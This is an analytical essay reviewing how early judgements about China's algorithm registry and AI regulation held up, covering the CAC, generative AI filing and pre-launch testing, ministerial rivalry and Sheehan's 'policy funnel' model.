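Some of the algorithms in the first batch of filings are harder to explain than others. Weibo could make its hot-search list fairly clear by publishing the weights, the time window and the rules for manual changes. Douyin has no comparably short formula to publish, because its model learns from users' behaviour. Someone with all the code would still need the model's learned parameters to know what it recommends. Officials could instead test such a system from outside, for example by opening several accounts, using each one differently and recording what the system recommends to each. This would not explain the model, but it might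 catch some breaches of the rules.

They also questioned whether the CAC's staff had the technical knowledge to understand the filings. They cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language". They do not name the report in their text, but it was probably the journalist Karen Hao's August 2022 article *China May Be Chasing Impossible Dream by Trying to Harness Internet Algorithms*, about whether governments are equipped for this kind of regulation. One meeting is weak evidence about a whole agency, and engineers use metaphors with most people outside their field. If the CAC had few specialists, though, longer filings would not have helped it much.

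Sheehan and Du nevertheless thought the registry was a reasonable place to start. Before it existed, they write, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". A rough outline of the country's influential algorithms could show the CAC what information it lacked, and so what to demand next. For instance, an official who reads Weibo's filing can at least ask how the company sets the interaction coefficient. Sheehan later said the registry had become "a cornerstone" of Chinese AI governance, after the CAC extended it to generative AI.

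Sheehan and Du compare this with China's early attempts to control internet access and social media. Those efforts also looked clumsy, and many people called them futile, but the government gradually learned how the technology and the industry worked and tightened its controls until it was satisfied. They leave open whether it could do the same with algorithms. The comparison works quite well for a hot-search list, where much depends on rules and staff decisions that a company can write down. It is weaker for a system like Douyin's, because officials cannot read a neural network the way a censor reads a post to decide whether to delete it.

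## How well have the early judgements held up?

### The CAC's lead

In January 2022 Sheehan expected the CAC to have more influence on Chinese AI regulation than CAICT or MOST. He was clearly right for the next two years, as the CAC drafted both major regulations that followed.

The first regulation dealt with "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. The CAC issued the draft alone on 28 January 2022, then signed the final version with MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security on 25 November. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), the main duties of providers are to review users' prompts and the output, put a digital watermark in everything their tools generate, and add a visible label to content that might mislead the public. If a tool edits someone's face or other biometric features, the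 provider must remind the user to get that person's consent.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the signing. The new rules technically covered chatbots because they applied to generated text, but the officials behind them had mainly worried about deepfakes. A label does little about a chatbot that gives false or politically unwelcome answers. The CAC therefore published another draft in April 2023, which Sheehan analysed that July. The draft would have required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a condition that no chatbot could reliably meet. The final interim measures on generative AI, also published in July, were much less strict.

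By then the CAC was losing some of its influence. In Differentiated Understanding's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, a podcast interview from 2026, Sheehan divides policy into three periods. MOST and MIIT led from 2017 to 2020, and the CAC from 2021 to 2023. During 2023, according to his contacts, the top leadership decided that policy leaned too far towards control when the economy was weak and China was behind the United States. It made the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), a powerful economic planning ministry, the coordinator of AI policy. Sheehan says the details remain secret, but the signatures on the regulations support his account. The NDRC signed none of them before 2023, then began to appear second on the list of signatories.

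The CAC still writes rules for AI that the public uses. In April 2026, it and four other departments issued measures on services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions, according to the news item *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). Sheehan's forecast holds for this kind of regulation, but not for AI policy as a whole. He had warned that the CAC's lead might not last, but he named MIIT and MOST, not the NDRC, as the bodies that might gain influence.

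### Trustworthy AI and ethics review

Sheehan thought CAICT's work on trustworthy AI would gain momentum if MIIT's leaders adopted it in their own policy documents. His later papers mention no such document. The work continued at CAICT's level. In September 2023 the AI Industry Alliance founded a committee on AI safety and security, led by a CAICT director, Shi Lin. That December the committee previewed a framework for managing AI risks.

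Sheehan's research for the 2024 paper suggests he had separated CAICT from the CAC too sharply. In early 2019 the CAC asked the alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content, which CAICT led. The committee drafted technical requirements and held workshops with companies and academics on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. By 2020 the alliance was offering certificates for "trustworthy" news recommendation systems. When Sheehan predicted in January 2022 that the CAC would need CAICT's help with testing, the two had already been working together for almost three years.

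His view that MOST's ethics approach was out of step has held up less well. In March 2022 the party and the State Council issued opinions on science ethics, based on the ministry's draft, that single out AI as an area of particular concern, as Sheehan noted the following year. In 2023 MOST and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review, which made self-supervision a legal duty by requiring organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up review committees.

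MOST fared less well than its idea. It signed neither the Recommendation Provisions nor the deep synthesis rules, and Sheehan wrote in 2023 that it had taken "a back seat" on targeted regulation. He thought it might recover as regulators turned to the underlying technology, partly because a new party commission on science would reportedly be housed in the ministry. But MIIT led the AI-specific ethics measures of April 2026. Sheehan was right to doubt MOST's power, but he underestimated how easily stronger bodies could take over its programme.

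### From registration to approval

Sheehan and Du's best-supported judgement is that the registry, however crude, would help the CAC make further demands. The deep synthesis rules extended the registry to companies that supply generative technology to other businesses. In practice, officials created a second, much harder procedure under the 2023 measures on generative AI, even though Article 17 only repeats the existing duties to file algorithms and assess their security.

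Bit Wise reconstructed it from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024:

1. The company makes an ordinary algorithm filing.
2. If the public can use the product, the company also needs a "large model" filing, which it makes through the provincial office of the CAC.
3. It submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
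4. It gives officials test accounts so that they can try the model before launch.
5. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

To pass the tests in a draft standard from October 2023, for example, a company had to keep objectionable material below 4 percent of each training dataset, and more than 90 percent of its model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse, so a company could not pass by making it refuse them all. A national standard on safety requirements took effect in 2025. It has become the benchmark for these filings in practice, according to Pi, Li and Singh (2026) in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*.

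Scholars disagreed about whether registration amounted to licensing. Sheehan wrote that regulators treated it "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, reported lawyers' observations that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence. The difference matters because licensing lets the state decide which models people may use.

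The interviews support Sheehan's view. Officials had access to models before launch and could keep them off the market. One lawyer said a company could not really fail, since it could always change its model and try again. But a company that cannot launch until officials are satisfied needs their permission, whatever the law calls it. The lawyers contradicted one another on some points, including who starts the process and whether provincial offices run the tests or just forward documents. Sheehan commented on a draft of the article, but this does not affect what the lawyers reported.

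Zhang's description fits another part of the current system quite well. An application that only calls an already filed model goes through a lighter registration with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts filings and registrations separately. The table combines its totals with those in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The figures in the 2024 row are the 2025 totals minus that year's additions.

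| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures do not show how hard it is to file successfully, because the government publishes only successful filings. The process may have become easier. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). An average of two months still suggests that filing is more than a formality.

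Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations in the original registry by November 2025, up from thirty algorithms on the first list. Nearly 88 percent involved generative AI, although the CAC built the registry for recommendation algorithms. Some companies also have a financial reason to file, because Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

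Pi and colleagues also partly explain what goes into the security self-assessment, a question Sheehan and Du had to leave open. The CAC has separate templates for seven types of algorithm. Those for recommendation and ranking focus on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, while those for generative AI emphasise national security, misinformation and harmful output. The assessments therefore cover more than censorship, but the completed reports remain secret, and Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials check them.

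They compare the Chinese system with Britain's register of algorithms used by public bodies. British departments publish much more about each system, but no regulator reviews the entries, and departments face no penalty for failing to file. In 2022, for example, two police forces registered a tool for grading the risk of domestic abuse and promised an impact assessment. By 2025 they had not added the assessment to the entry, and only other sources revealed that they had put the project on hold.

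Pi and colleagues classify the Chinese system as one that requires approval before a product reaches the market. This is accurate for public generative AI but too broad for recommendation algorithms, which companies may file up to 10 working days after launch under the Provisions. App stores have narrowed the difference, since some now require a registration number before they list an app. Pi and colleagues also borrow Sheehan's 2023 description of the registry as "regulatory scaffolding", a reusable structure on which officials can build later rules. The growth in filings is better evidence for his view than their use of his phrase.

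Not filing has become a serious matter. The CAC may take down public AI services that have not filed, particularly if they have many users or produce illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Foreign companies have to file too. Apple Intelligence was among seven on-phone AI services listed as having filed in 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the original registry website with a single system for algorithms, generative AI and blockchain services, as the technology news site IT之家 reported. The public can search it by company, filing name or number, which makes filings easier to find but not necessarily more informative.

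### Explanations and foreign influence

In January 2022, Sheehan hoped that China would become a large test of whether companies can explain their algorithms, but there is little evidence that it has.

The off-switches did appear, and a Chinese commentator tried them on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao when the Provisions took effect in March 2022. The commentator, an IT professional, reported having trouble finding the option in several major apps even when looking for it, and suggested that apps should have to ask permission before personalising. CSIS translated the article as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. It describes one person's experience in the first weeks of the rules, and companies may have moved the switches since.

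The same commentator hoped the Provisions would push companies away from deep learning and towards algorithms that people can audit, but Douyin's filing that August still described a deep-learning model. The commentator also doubted officials could verify companies' audits. A single illegal post can show that a platform's content checks failed, whereas the effects of a recommendation algorithm only show up in statistics collected over a long period.

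With generative AI, regulators largely avoided this problem by testing what models say. This lets them control a model even if no one can explain it, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know why an algorithm treated them badly. China has therefore tried testing AI on a large scale, mainly for political and other sensitive content, and explaining it on a much smaller scale.

Evidence that other countries borrowed from China is also weak. Pi and colleagues list algorithm registers in Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and several American cities, but do not trace any to China. The registers they describe in detail also differ in purpose from China's. Britain's, for example, covers the government's own algorithms.

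If anything, the influence may have gone from the United States to China. Sheehan reports that an expert whom the CAC consulted on the Recommendation Provisions pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies. He treats this only as a possible inspiration. The Chinese legal scholar Liu Deliang had already called for a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu.

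Chinese rules did affect American debate in one respect. When Senator Chuck Schumer announced plans to regulate AI in 2023, he called China's efforts a "wake up call", though he was using them as a reason to compete, not as a model. By then, Sheehan had concluded that Beijing saw global leadership in regulation as only a "nice-to-have". Chinese policy advisers had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act, and found Europe's slow progress inconvenient.

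### From rival ministries to a policy funnel

In the January 2022 commentary, Sheehan explained Chinese AI policy mostly through competition between government bodies. He had begun to widen this account by the end of that year, in the article with Du on food delivery workers. In 2023 he turned it into a model that he calls the "policy funnel", with four layers:

- *Real-world roots*: a new technology, business or scandal creates a problem.
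- *Xi Jinping and party ideology*: these determine how officials understand the problem and which solutions are acceptable.
- *The "world of ideas"*: scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about what to do.
- *The bureaucracy*: party and state bodies write the rules and bargain over them.

Ministries still compete in the last stage of policymaking, but much of a regulation's content may come from elsewhere. Sheehan traces each term and requirement in the final text back to its earliest appearances.

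On recommendation algorithms, Sheehan looks at Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. In December 2016 the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal that month, and in September 2017 its website ran three articles in three days attacking such algorithms. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan thinks the party's main objection was that it could no longer hold an editor responsible for which stories people saw. The Provisions address this concern directly by requiring platforms to promote official values and intervene manually in hot-search lists.

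The protection for delivery workers has different origins. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of couriers who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet deadlines set by algorithms. The article drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists, including Sun Ping, and caused a public outcry. In July 2021 seven agencies told platforms not to set delivery times with "the strictest algorithm", and the CAC's draft Provisions followed a month later. Sheehan lists the worker protection among the additions to the final text, but by his own chronology the August draft already included it.

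Companies did respond. An engineering manager at one delivery platform told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan said in a public filing that it calculates four estimates of delivery time and uses the longest. Sheehan does not claim that couriers' lives improved much. The authorities also detained leaders of couriers' strikes during these years, so journalists and academics could influence the rules in a way organised workers could not.

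The *Renwu* case is the strongest evidence for the funnel, because advisers who helped draft the Provisions told Sheehan that the article had prompted the clause. The Toutiao account is convincing but relies more on the order of events. Tencent's research institute promoted the term "deep synthesis" in 2020 as a neutral alternative to "deepfake", and the CAC later adopted it, but Sheehan could not establish how it got into the draft.

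The model explains past regulations better than it predicts new ones. Sheehan starts from rules that the government adopted, so his cases don't show how often a public outcry or a company's proposal did not lead to a rule. The layers are also loose enough to fit many histories, and he says that ideas "pinball" between them. In 2023 he thought a draft of a national AI law could come out late that year or in 2024, but the government published none in either year.

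Sheehan still looks beyond official statements, however. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed his essay as "fearmongering". In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) also examined the Chinese technology press and spoke to people in the policy community. They found more scepticism than outright rejection, and some influential people interested in slowing down.
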